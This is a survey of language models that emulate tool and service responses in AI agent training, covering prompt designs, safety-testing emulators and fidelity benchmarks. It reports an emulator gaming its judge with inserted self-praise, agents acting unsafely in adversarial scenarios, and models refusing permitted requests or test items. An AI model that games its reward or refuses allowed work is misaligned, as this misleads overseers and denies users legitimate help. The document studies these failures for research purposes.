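# Language models emulating tool and service responses during agent training

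## What it means for a language model to stand in for a tool

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a shop's order database. It learns largely by practice, which requires many calls. The real services are often too slow, expensive or risky to call that many times, so developers replace them with a second language model. This model, the emulator, reads each call and writes text that the tool might have returned, such as an invented list of a customer's past orders.

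Research papers also call such a model a simulator or a world model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and found that researchers in robotics, computer vision and language modelling mean different things by "world model". The core idea is that the agent picks an action and the world model predicts what happens next.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, explains tool calls with a question about the weather in Paris. The developer gives the model a written description of a tool, `get_weather`, which takes a location. The model has no weather data of its own, so it replies to the question with a structured request in JSON, a text format for data:

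`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris"}}`

The developer's program reads the arguments, runs the query and adds the response to the conversation:

`{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`

The program then runs the model again on the longer conversation, and the model tells the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris. Suppose the user had also wanted the forecast sent to Bob. The model would then write another call before its answer:

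`{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"to": "Bob", "body": "It is 25 degrees in Paris today."}}`

The program would send the message and return a confirmation. The loop continues until the model writes a reply that contains no call. The sequence of calls and responses in one attempt at a task is a trajectory, and trajectories can be long. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average task in AppWorld, a test set built around nine everyday applications, takes 45 calls to ten different APIs. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another.

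The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that it receives the tool's schema (a description of the tool's name and arguments) and the returned result, but never the code that produced the result. Any program that returns text in the right format can therefore take the tool's place. The model has only the text to judge whether a reading of 25 degrees came from a weather station or from another language model.

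### Why training takes so many calls

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect trajectories of completed tasks, usually produced by a stronger model, and adjust the agent's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the same text at the same points. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) applies this only to the agent's own words and masks the user's messages and the tools' responses. The examples must still include a response to every tool call, because the right next call depends on it, so developers need a source for these responses. Covering more APIs makes this harder. Lee and colleagues argue that an agent trained on a narrow set of APIs overfits to them, and their own training set spans 1,062 APIs and 13,500 trajectories.

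In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the tasks itself. Each attempt earns a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents reinforcement learning as the remedy for supervised fine-tuning's poor handling of situations outside its examples. But nobody can collect all the tool responses beforehand, because the agent's calls change as its weights change. Something has to answer every call the agent makes, including calls that no sensible person would make.

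The usual algorithm in this work is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model attempts the same problem $G$ times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive $A_i$, the "advantage", and lowers it where $A_i$ is negative. If one attempt in four succeeds and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. An older algorithm, PPO, trained a separate network to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead saves memory but requires several attempts at each task. *RePO* (2025) points out that when all attempts in a group receive the same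 reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. Calls made on tasks that are far too hard or far too easy for the agent are therefore wasted.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. Its problems involved no tools, so the attempts required only computation. With tools, each attempt is a series of calls. Li and colleagues ran 16 attempts per task with up to 40 rounds of interaction in each, or up to 640 rounds per task in each training step. They trained for 64 steps, so with 32 tasks per step, such a run could reach 1.3 million rounds. Ren and colleagues also mention millions of interactions.

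### Reasons for replacing the real service

Small delays matter when training requires many searches. Ren and colleagues give the example of Jina Search, a commercial web search API. A query typically takes two to three seconds, and a provider may allow 100 queries a minute. At that limit, one million searches take about a week of uninterrupted querying. Forty searches in a row add 80 to 120 seconds to a single attempt.

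Whether emulation saves money depends on the tool and the emulator, since an emulator also costs money to run. Ren and colleagues kept the cost down by using a small emulator with 1.5 billion parameters. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, used four of their eight graphics processors to run an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the tool responses, played the user and scored the results. Li and colleagues used o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, so every emulated response required a call to an outside service.

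Providers of real services also change their formats or withdraw APIs, and developers have to write and maintain a connection to each service. An outage during a training run lowers the agent's rewards for reasons unrelated to its choices. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this instability, along with cost and privacy, as a reason to keep live APIs out of training altogether.

Even if every call were free and instant, the lasting effects of some actions would still be an obstacle. OpenAI's guide lists issuing refunds as a possible tool action, and an agent early in training will issue wrong ones. GRPO makes this worse because the attempts in a group should all start from the same situation. If the first attempt cancels an order, the other fifteen can't cancel it unless the service can be reset, and live services rarely can be.

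Some systems are closed to outsiders. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a company's internal software, for which the code, data or infrastructure may be unavailable while logs of past use survive. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, makes a similar case in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), but values emulation for the control it offers and says that cost reduction is not its motive. For example, a developer can instruct the emulator to imitate a computer with only two gigabytes of free disk space, so that a large software package downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. An agent might take a long time to encounter this failure on real machines.

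Many developers write a working copy of the service in ordinary code. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compares this approach with using real applications and language-model emulators. It describes real applications as the most faithful option, though the easily accessible ones are often simple tools that only read data. Code behaves the same way every time but typically takes extensive manual work. According to the paper, emulators are easy to scale, but they invent facts and lose track of state. The paper is not a neutral source, since it proposes converting real tools into code automatically. Lee and colleagues add that someone must also fill a coded copy with believable data, which they consider the harder part. AppWorld offers 457 working APIs. Lee and colleagues produced more than twice as many from a list of twelve subject areas, but theirs exist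 only as written specifications, and the emulator supplies all the behaviour.

### What an emulator computes

In a lightly simplified form of the notation that Long and colleagues use, one step of a real environment is

$$o_t,\, s_t \sim \text{Service}(s_{t-1},\, c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the agent's call at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the response, which many papers call the observation. The letter $s$ stands for the state, $s_{t-1}$ before the call and $s_t$ after it: everything in the service that later responses depend on, such as records, files and permissions. The service takes its stored state and the call, and from these it produces a response and a new state. An emulator in its basic form replaces this with

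$$\hat{o}_t \sim \text{Model}_{\theta}(d,\, h_t,\, c_t)$$

where $d$ is a written description of the environment, $h_t$ is the history of calls and responses so far, and $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights. The hat marks a prediction. The model samples a likely response, in the same way that it would continue any other text.

The right-hand side no longer includes the stored state, and the left-hand side no longer includes a new one. Long and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an agent that deletes `report.txt` and tries to read it many turns later. The command line prints nothing when the file is deleted. On the later read, a real computer checks its disk, finds no such file and returns an error. The emulator has no disk, so it has to work out from the transcript that an earlier command, which printed nothing, removed the file.

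Developers can write the state, or part of it, into the prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) treats this as the normal case but notes that a realistic state may be too large to fit, so the prompt omits facts the response depends on and includes many irrelevant ones. For example, a mail server routinely searches mailboxes with 40,000 messages, but that many messages would be awkward to paste into a prompt.

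Often there is no underlying state, and the emulator creates one as it goes. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user wants every item over $20 removed from a food-delivery cart. The agent calls `show_cart`. No cart exists, so the emulator writes one, with a ribeye at $28.99, a salmon at $24.50 and three cheaper dishes, for a total of $126.00. The agent removes the two expensive items, and the emulator returns new totals of $94.54 and $67.96. A second `show_cart` lists only the cheaper dishes. The sums are right to the cent, assuming a constant tax rate of 8.5 percent. This is a favourable example, chosen for publication, and the system checks each response for format and consistency before the agent receives it. Still, it shows that the state of an emulated service is held in the transcript. Each response, including any mistake in it, becomes part of the history from which the emulator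 writes the next one.

An emulator composes a response to any call it receives, unlike a hand-written mock, which is code whose author decided in advance what each call returns. It writes only what the tools return, while a simulated user writes the human's messages to the agent.

Tang and colleagues argue that an agent can learn useful things from invented tool responses. In their example, a weather tool reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle on April 18. They consider whether it really rained less important than whether the agent chose the right tool, passed the right city and date, read the returned fields and gave an answer consistent with them. This argument is persuasive for the mechanics of calling a tool, but less so when the agent must learn how the service itself behaves. For example, a booking may fail because an earlier call took the last seat. If the emulator doesn't account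 for the earlier call, it will confirm the booking, and the agent will learn that such bookings succeed.

### From data generation to reinforcement learning

Early emulators served mainly to produce training examples. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT act as the tool for calls such as `getHolidays` with Japan and 2024 as arguments, and collected 3,938 examples covering more than 400 tools without connecting to any of them. ToolEmu (2023) used emulated tools to look for dangerous mistakes by agents, and StableToolBench (2024) emulated responses for a benchmark whose live APIs kept changing or failing. In 2025 emulators were used in reinforcement learning, where they had to respond to an agent that was still changing. ZeroSearch replaced a web search engine, and Simia-RL, the method of Li and colleagues, replaced office software and the booking and order systems of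 an airline and a shop. By June 2026 the Qwen Team had trained emulators on more than ten million recorded trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including Android phones and desktop computers whose screens the emulator describes in text.

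## How a prompted model produces a tool response

A prompted emulator is a general-purpose language model that hasn't been trained to emulate tools. It has general knowledge of how airlines or file systems work, but everything specific to the service must come from its prompt. Li and colleagues published the prompts for Simia and an example of a complete call. In the example, an airline reservation agent calls `get_user_details` for the user `nina_cho_7712`. No customer database exists, so the emulator must write the customer's record.

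### What the prompt contains

One part of the prompt is the tool specification, which lists the available tools and their arguments. Without it, the emulator couldn't recognize calls to tools that the service doesn't have, and would probably answer them. The quality of the specification matters more than it would for real software, because a poorly described tool may still work as code, but an emulator would have to guess what it does. Tang and colleagues took the tool descriptions for their system, TRUSTEE, from a public marketplace of web APIs. They used a language model to remove tools with names such as "api" or "hello", and tools whose parameter descriptions only repeated the parameter's name.

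Simia's prompt also describes the expected response format. This keeps the emulator from replying in conversational prose, or from naming a field `email` in one response and `email_address` in the next.

The policy rules state what the service allows, for example which tickets a customer may cancel. They prevent responses that contradict the company's terms, but they can also make the emulator too strict. Booking software often accepts actions that company policy forbids and relies on employees to know the policy. An emulator with the policy in its prompt may refuse such a call, which gives the agent a warning that the real software would not give.

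The interaction history lets the model keep its responses consistent with earlier ones. If an earlier response gave a customer a reservation numbered T702LM, the customer's record should list it. Long histories take a lot of compute to process, and some developers shorten them. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) describes a training method for long sequences of calls in which the emulator receives only the recent part of the history. Tasks in Toolathlon, one of the paper's three benchmarks, take 13.5 calls on average, so an early change may no longer be in the prompt when a later response depends on it.

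Simia adds a reference trajectory, a recorded conversation from which the emulator can take field names and actual values. If the recording contains the requested data, the emulator doesn't need to invent it.

Some prompts also include the initial state. Simia's prompt for office tasks has a slot for "testbed data", the material the task starts with, which for a scheduling task might be the existing calendar entries. Without those entries, an emulator could invent a fully booked week and make the task impossible. Li and colleagues describe Simia as working without access to actual testbed data, but that description fits their airline prompt better than their office prompt.

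The last part of the prompt is the tool call. The office prompt also names the open application, because an action that is valid in the calendar may be invalid in the spreadsheet.

### Checking the call

Before writing any data, the emulator has to determine whether the call should get a normal response. A real service rejects JSON with a missing bracket. Language models are good at guessing what damaged text was meant to say, so an emulator that isn't told to reject malformed calls may answer them anyway. The agent would then never learn the correct syntax.

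Simia's airline prompt tells the emulator to check the call's format first. The agent must place its call between a pair of tags and write it in valid JSON. If it doesn't, the emulator returns an error message explaining the mistake instead of a tool response. In the office prompt, the emulator compares the action with the list of permitted actions. A wrong application, a wrong action name or a missing parameter means immediate failure. The prompt repeats this rule in several places, presumably because the emulator didn't always follow it.

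TRUSTEE's prompt tells the emulator to check five things: whether it can parse the call, whether the tool exists, whether all required arguments are present, whether they have the right types, and whether their values are "realistic and contextually appropriate". Ordinary code could do the first four checks without error and with almost no compute. The fifth requires judgement and may make the emulator behave differently from a real tool. For example, a weather service rejects a date it can't read, but it doesn't check whether the user had a reason to ask about that date.

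### Writing the customer record

Under Simia's airline prompt, once a call has passed the format check, the emulator must include any related results from the reference conversation in its response. If there are none, it must generate "reasonable results" from the call's arguments.

The published example takes the second branch. The model's reasoning notes that the reference trajectory has no call to `get_user_details`, so it must construct a response from the policy and the existing data. It consults the reservation details already available and decides to fill the other fields with plausible values. The record it returns contains these fields:

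| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User ID | `nina_cho_7712` |
| Email | `nina.cho@example.com` |
| Address | 123 Main St, New York, NY |
| Date of birth | 1990-03-22 |
| Payment method | credit card, ID `credit_card_501290` |
| Membership level | regular |
| Reservation | `T702LM` |

The user ID comes from the call. The reservation number, and perhaps the card, would come from the reservation details. The email and street address appear to be made up.

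For most tasks an invented street address does no harm, but the membership level could matter a great deal. For example, if the airline gives higher-ranking members a free bag, the emulator's choice of "regular" determines whether the agent should charge for a bag.

The first branch is also difficult, because the emulator must judge which results are "related". If the reference conversation shows a reservation as active but the agent has just cancelled it, copying the recorded result would wrongly show the reservation as still active. The prompt includes an instruction to adjust the reference pattern to the current conversation, but no procedure for doing so.

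Random sampling is another complication, because Li and colleagues ran their emulator at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable variety in the output. Where the reference conversation gives no information, the emulator may produce a slightly different version of Nina Cho in each of the 16 attempts at a task, and some versions may be easier to serve than others.

Tang and colleagues' prompt gives more detailed instructions about what invented values should look like. It asks for concrete data without placeholders and includes pairs of examples: `sarah.chen@techcorp.com` is better than `user@example.com`, and `ProjectReport 2024 Q1.pdf` is better than `file1.txt`. Nina Cho's email address is poor by this standard. Realistic names make the exercise look more like real work without making the content any more accurate.

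### Turning the output into a response

The emulator's output is still raw text. Chat models tend to introduce their answers ("Here is the result") and format them for a human reader. Neither belongs in an API response, and an agent trained on such text would learn to rely on explanations that real tools don't provide.

PhGPO's system prompt tells the emulator to write only the tool's output, and a program then strips common introductory phrases and formatting marks from the response. This leaves a short piece of JSON, a status message or a brief summary of results. The clean-up also matters because the wording of an invented response can directly change the agent's reward. The training program adds 0.5 for a valid result and subtracts 0.5 when it detects an error or a timeout.

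Simia's office emulator and TRUSTEE's emulator return JSON so that a program can parse their output. The office emulator's JSON has one field for success or failure and another for the observation. TRUSTEE's has a field for the result and another for a score of −1, 0 or 1, which rates how well the call served the user. Tang and colleagues got mixed results from training on these per-call scores, and by default they use only a final score for the whole trajectory.

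Sometimes the output also has to indicate that the task is over. In PhGPO, the emulator adds an end marker on a separate line if it judges that the history now completes the user's request. The program removes the marker before the agent sees the response and stores the signal separately, which saves a second model call. It also removes old markers from the history it passes to the emulator. Simia's airline emulator has a similar marker, but the same prompt makes it write the customer's messages as well as the tool responses.

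If the emulator fails or is unavailable, PhGPO can draw a response from a pool of prepared outputs, or use a simple template as a last resort. This keeps a long training run going, although a prepared output may have little to do with the call. In Simia's other pipeline, one model writes entire conversations for supervised training. A program then fixes unescaped quotation marks and missing brackets in the calls, and discards conversations that use tools outside the permitted list or that it can't parse reliably.

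### How the designs compare

The four prompts differ mainly in what they give the emulator to work from.

| | Simia, airline and shop | Simia, office | PhGPO | TRUSTEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools described | all available | all available | the one called | all available |
| History | whole conversation | earlier actions | recent calls only | whole conversation |
| Source of existing facts | reference conversation | initial data for the task | none | none |
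| What it learns of the task | rules and reference conversation | task text | task name and user's request | user's full intent |
| Output | plain message | JSON with success flag | plain text, optional end marker | JSON with score |

Simia's prompts are the most closely tied to existing material, which makes them the hardest to extend to a new service, because someone must first supply reference conversations or initial data. PhGPO and TRUSTEE need only tool descriptions and a task, but their emulators must make up every record that isn't already in the history. PhGPO uses a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and TRUSTEE uses one with 8 billion. The smaller model may explain why TRUSTEE's prompt gives so many more instructions.

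### Information that the agent cannot see

The emulator often has information that the agent lacks. Tang and colleagues call this privileged knowledge and describe it with two sets:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{agent}} = \{\tau\} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{I}_{\text{env}} = \{\tau,\, g,\, p,\, c,\, D\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory so far, which both the agent and the simulated environment can see. The environment also has the user's goal $g$, a description $p$ of the user, the list $c$ of tools that the agent should call, and the difficulty level $D$. In TRUSTEE, the language model has a separate prompt for each of its roles. The tool emulator receives the user's goal, and only the judge that scores the finished trajectory also receives the expected calls.

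Knowing the user's goal helps an emulator when the opening request is vague. Suppose the user wants to send the first-quarter sales report to a manager but begins by asking for help with "something from last quarter", and the agent lists the files in a folder. An emulator that knows only the call and the opening message might invent a folder of holiday photographs, which would make the task impossible and give the agent a low reward for a sensible first step. If it also knows the goal, it can put the report in the folder, give it a believable name and keep that name in later responses. The goal partly replaces the database of a real service by fixing some facts before the agent asks about them.

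Simia does something similar with its reference conversation. If this recording covers the same task, it gives the emulator the calls that led to a solution and their results, while the agent has to find a solution on its own.

Tang and colleagues argue that the emulator's privileged knowledge itself helps the agent learn, because each response is a noisy signal about the hidden goal. As the agent learns to earn higher rewards, its trajectories carry more information about that goal, even though it never sees the goal directly. They present this as a conceptual argument, not a proof. One drawback is that an emulator with access to the goal can include hints that would be absent from the responses of a real file system, which has no information about what the user wants. In the worst case, the emulator can reveal the answer.

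The experimental evidence is modest. Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with and without the user's goal in the environment's prompts. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool calls, the agent scored 46.4 with the goal and 43.0 without it, compared with 39.9 before training. The 95 percent confidence interval around 46.4 runs from 42.9 to 49.8, which just includes the lower result. In the run without the goal, they also removed it from the simulated user and the judge, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from better tool responses.

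### Adversarial emulators for safety testing

Hidden information can make tasks dangerous as well as solvable. Safety researchers want to know what an agent does when a document contains confidential data or an email contains a malicious link. ToolEmu, an early safety test by Ruan and colleagues, has 144 tasks.

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built on that work with AutoSafe, a system that has two emulators, both running on GPT-4o. The standard emulator receives the user's instruction, the history and the current action, and writes what the tool would return in an ordinary situation. The adversarial emulator also receives a description of the task's risks, and is told to produce a realistic result that is risky in itself or could lead the agent into harm.

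In one example, a user asks the agent to post the contents of a manuscript file on Twitter. The agent opens the file with the command `cat manuscript.txt`, and the standard emulator returns a harmless sentence about moments of joy. Given the same instruction and command, the adversarial emulator returns a note in which the writer reveals a payment of $10,000 and calls a colleague named Andrew an idiot. Posting this note would publish private information and an insult, so a careful agent should stop and ask.

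AutoSafe uses such responses to search for failures. Another language model judges each action before the emulator responds to it. If the action is safe, the emulator writes a response and the agent continues, for up to 15 steps. The search stops at the first unsafe action, and the system saves the instruction and the history before that action as a risk scenario. The agent took an average of 2.6 steps to reach an unsafe action. Each scenario cost about ten cents and took about a minute to generate.

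The judge evaluates the action and its likely consequences rather than relying on the emulated result. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes everything on a computer. The emulator might respond that the agent lacks permission, so nothing happens in the simulation. The command is still unsafe, because a real machine might have carried it out. This rule protects the test from one kind of emulator error, though the emulator's responses still determine which situations the agent gets into.

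Zhou and colleagues derived 50 of their test scenarios from ToolEmu's tasks and generated another 50 themselves. By their classification, two thirds of the ToolEmu scenarios have instructions that leave out something important, and none involve a malicious user. In the generated scenarios, 28 percent of the instructions are malicious. The best of four commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose a safe action in 38 percent of the ToolEmu scenarios, and GPT-4 did so in 29 percent. These figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, since the search keeps only situations in which an agent has already acted unsafely.

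Zhou and colleagues checked the judge by having three people label actions as safe or unsafe. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with one another at 0.63 and with the judge at 0.51, so the judge is somewhat less reliable than a human annotator. The comparison doesn't test whether the emulated situations were realistic.

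A smaller test addresses that question more directly. The annotators ran terminal commands on real systems and assembled 32 cases with safety risks. Eight models without AutoSafe's training acted safely in 19 to 47 percent of the cases. After training on AutoSafe's scenarios, four of those models acted safely in 59 to 72 percent. The exact percentages mean little with only 32 cases, but all four models improved by a large margin, which suggests that what they learned from invented dangers carried over to real ones.

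## Invented facts in responses and how fidelity is measured

An invented street address like Nina Cho's is usually harmless. But if an emulator makes up a software test result, the agent might conclude that broken code works. Before researchers can measure fidelity, meaning how closely emulated responses match the real tool's, they have to decide which details need to match.

### Three kinds of content

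*Qwen-AgentWorld* divides response content into three types. Deterministic content follows entirely from the call and earlier events in the session. If the agent writes `port=8080` to a file and then prints the file, the only correct response is `port=8080`, and an emulator that returns another plausible value, such as `port=8000`, has made an error.

Pre-existing content is anything that was in the environment before the session began, such as installed software or a file that the agent didn't write. An emulator has no information about which version of the `gcc` compiler a particular machine has, so it can report any believable version. Version 47 would be an error because no such release exists.

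Runtime metadata consists of details that a computer assigns as it runs, such as timestamps, process numbers and memory addresses. If the real computer gave a process the number 18204 and the emulator gives it 42731, the difference is not an error. But a timestamp earlier than the previous command's would be an error.

Pre-existing content becomes fixed once the agent has seen it. An emulator that has reported version 11.4.0, for example, must report the same version the next time. For terminal sessions, the scoring instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* allow the emulator to invent plausible details that the session hasn't yet revealed, but not to contradict what it has already shown.

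Some deterministic content is hard for a language model to work out. In one example from the paper, the agent asks for the size of a file whose contents appeared several turns earlier. The emulator counts the characters, including the invisible line breaks, and gets the correct answer of 53 bytes. In another, it recognizes that it can't compute the output of a seeded random number generator and only produces output in the right format. A real computer would return the same numbers every time, so a task that depends on those numbers can't work in emulation.

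Public facts don't fit fully into any of the three types. A film's IMDb page existed before the session, but it has one correct address that anyone can look up. In a search for the film *Big Eyes*, an early version of the Qwen emulator returned an IMDb address with a plausible but made-up title number. The scoring instructions are therefore stricter for search, where a response that contradicts the reference answer gets no credit for factuality, however believable it is. For other tool calls, they require public names and identifiers to match exactly but allow reasonable variation in live measurements.

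### Ways to score a response

The simplest test is whether the emulated response exactly matches a recording of the real one. This works for deterministic content, but it rejects a good response just because a process number differs. Graders can instead allow harmless differences. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), a test set from the company Patronus AI, uses a program that ignores differences such as the order of fields in JSON but fails a response for any wrong value. When the program can't decide, for example because the emulator has stated the outcome of a game in different words, a language model decides. On 130 borderline examples, its decisions matched the researchers' provisional rulings 79 percent of the time.

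An emulator's response may differ from the real one because the emulator lacked a record that the service had, such as a particular user's account, even if it emulates the tool correctly. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on personal applications, controls for this by inferring from each recording what the service must have contained before the call and giving the emulator that information. Any remaining differences are more likely to come from the emulator's behaviour.

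Text similarity measures give partial credit. BLEU, developed for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Embedding similarity converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. Both can miss small but serious errors. If a response gives a bank balance as 2100 instead of 1200 but is otherwise unchanged, its similarity score stays high.

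If no recording exists, a judge model can rate the response using only the call, the tool's documentation and perhaps the session history. It can assess plausibility but can't detect an error that fits the context. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scored emulators both with this kind of judge and by similarity to real responses. For successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, the judge rated OpenAI's o1-preview higher than an emulator the researchers had trained on recorded calls, by 7.67 to 6.86 out of 10. Yet o1-preview's responses were less similar to the real ones, with a BLEU score of 19.2 against 35.6.

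Judges of this kind can also reject correct responses. Saban and colleagues had a language model rate responses that came from running real code, without indicating that they were correct. In one group of 78 responses, it gave nine of them low marks for consistency with the session history, although all six human annotators had given those nine full marks. In five of the nine, the judge had recalculated a sum, count or code and got a result that differed from the program's. In the other four, it expected behaviour that the environment didn't show.

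Tang and colleagues evaluated TRUSTEE using a judge that had no real responses for comparison. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave TRUSTEE's emulated tools an average of 3.77 out of 5. A different set of tools, which keep records between calls, scored 4.82. However, an agent trained on the second set improved less on every part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The judge's higher score didn't predict this weaker training result, which may be because the second set was much smaller.

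Giving the judge the real response makes its task easier, because it only has to compare two texts. However, the judge can mark down an acceptable response that differs from the real one, and wording can still influence its score. While training an emulator with such a judge, the Qwen Team found that the emulator learned to insert self-praise into its responses, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes several countermeasures, including exact matching for deterministic content, where self-praise does not raise the score.

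The judge can also take a kind of Turing test, in which it receives a real response and an emulated one in random order and has to identify the real one. This test doesn't measure whether the difference would matter to an agent, so an emulator could fail because of an unusual turn of phrase. The test also stops working when the emulator does well, because the judge can only guess between two nearly identical responses. When the Qwen Team asked a judge whether a response could have come from a real environment and used the verdict as a training reward, the emulator barely improved.

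These methods all score responses one at a time. *Gecko* (2026) instead tests whether emulated responses contain enough information to tell whether an agent has completed its task. The researchers took GPT-4o's solutions to problems from the Berkeley leaderboard, where the official program had labelled each one a success or a failure. A judge model then assessed the same solutions from their tool responses. It recognized 96.7 percent of the successes with real responses and 91.3 percent with emulated ones. It recognized 87.5 percent of the failures in both cases. So the emulated responses preserved most of the information the judge needed, at least for tasks like these.

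### AgentWorldBench

The Qwen Team published AgentWorldBench in June 2026 together with its emulators. It has 2,170 samples from seven domains: tool calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools), web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Each sample contains the history of a real session and the agent's next action. The emulator writes the response, and a judge compares it with what the real environment returned.

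The team obtained the sessions by running five models as agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks. Two Claude models produced all the sessions in the four text domains, and three Qwen models helped with the screen-based domains. From each text session, the team took the first turn, the last turn and three in between, and later kept a random half of all samples. The first turn tests how well an emulator starts with no history, and the last has the most history to take into account. Histories can be long, averaging 59,300 tokens (pieces of words) for MCP, partly because the prompt has to describe every tool.

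The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Format is whether the response is structured correctly, for example as valid JSON. Factuality is whether the stated facts are correct, and consistency is whether they agree with one another and with earlier turns. Realism is whether the response matches the environment's typical behaviour and style. Quality is whether it includes everything important without unnecessary text. The final score is the average of the five, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

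The team compared Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as judges, and chose GPT-5.2 because it was best at telling real responses from emulated ones. Gemini gave the highest marks and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three ranked the emulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. All three scored the emulators lowest on factuality and highest on format and consistency. Since the judges come from different companies, the ranking probably doesn't reflect a judge's bias toward its own company's models. But they all worked from the same kind of instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that people would give similar marks.

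The table shows the eight highest-scoring systems from three of the paper's categories: its own final emulators, leading commercial models, and other companies' open models. It omits the team's smaller emulator, which averaged 56.39.

| Model | MCP | Search | Command line | Software engineering | All seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 68.24 | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 | 58.71 |
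| GPT-5.4 | 70.10 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.90 | 29.30 | 57.51 | 64.55 | 57.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.93 | 35.14 | 59.18 | 64.10 | 56.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.00 | 28.79 | 56.98 | 64.52 | 56.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.07 | 30.21 | 52.47 | 59.07 | 54.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.23 | 27.48 | 52.54 | 58.77 | 53.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.27 | 27.61 | 51.26 | 59.44 | 52.97 |

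The team's own emulator came first, but it led GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, by less than half a point. Search was by far the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82. A search engine's results depend on a vast, changing collection of pages, and an emulator can only recall or invent those results. Newer models weren't always better emulators. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15 points lower than Opus 4.6 on MCP calls.

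As a second measure, *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses small programs to check specific behaviour, such as whether deleting a missing file produces an error. GPT-5.4 passed 72.9 percent of these checks. The paper's text ranks the largest Qwen emulator second with 67.1 percent, but its results table shows higher scores for Claude Opus 4.6 (70.7) and Sonnet 4.6 (67.6). The checks aren't fully independent of the judge, because the team kept only those whose results agreed with the judge's labels.

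### Results from newer models

All the models in the table date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In October 2026, Long and colleagues published scores for two newer models on four of the seven domains, using the same prompts and judge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76 on the command line, 65.87 on software engineering, 62.80 on Android and 54.23 on web browsing. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 in software engineering and two to three points higher in the other three domains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 60.65 on the command line, just above the best score from June. The new scores don't cover search, the domain with the most room for improvement.

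GlobeBench, also from October, shows a larger jump. Saban and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,632 items from programming, business tools, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. They obtained each correct response by running the final action in fixed software. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.6 percent of the items, Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 23.7 percent. All 20 models failed the same 631 items. Patronus AI's own emulator came nineteenth, so the company had little reason to choose this test for publicity.

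The smaller Qwen emulator solved only 14.5 percent of GlobeBench items, although it had scored 56.39 on AgentWorldBench. The two scores are not directly comparable, because AgentWorldBench gives partial credit for a well-formatted response with some wrong facts, while a GlobeBench item fails if a single value is wrong. Many GlobeBench items are also deliberately difficult, and more than half run on simulators with rules the researchers wrote. Neither score estimates the share of usable responses in an ordinary training run.

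GlobeBench shows what typical errors look like. Among the failed responses, 53 percent contained at least one wrong value, another 23 percent had only missing or unsupported fields, and the remaining 24 percent had no fields to compare. GPT-6 Astra and several other leading models almost always returned valid JSON, so their errors were usually wrong facts in a well-formed response. In one example, the correct response depends on a number that the session never displays, so the emulator has to work it out from the history. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 instead of 89 and refused a request that the software allowed. It applied every rule correctly to the wrong number, so a judge that checked only this later reasoning would have missed the error.

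Safety filters are another obstacle for general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 of the test items, mostly because its safeguards against cyberattacks blocked them, and each refusal counted as a failure. It solved 26 percent of all items and about 45 percent of those it answered, though the answered items may have differed in difficulty from the refused ones.

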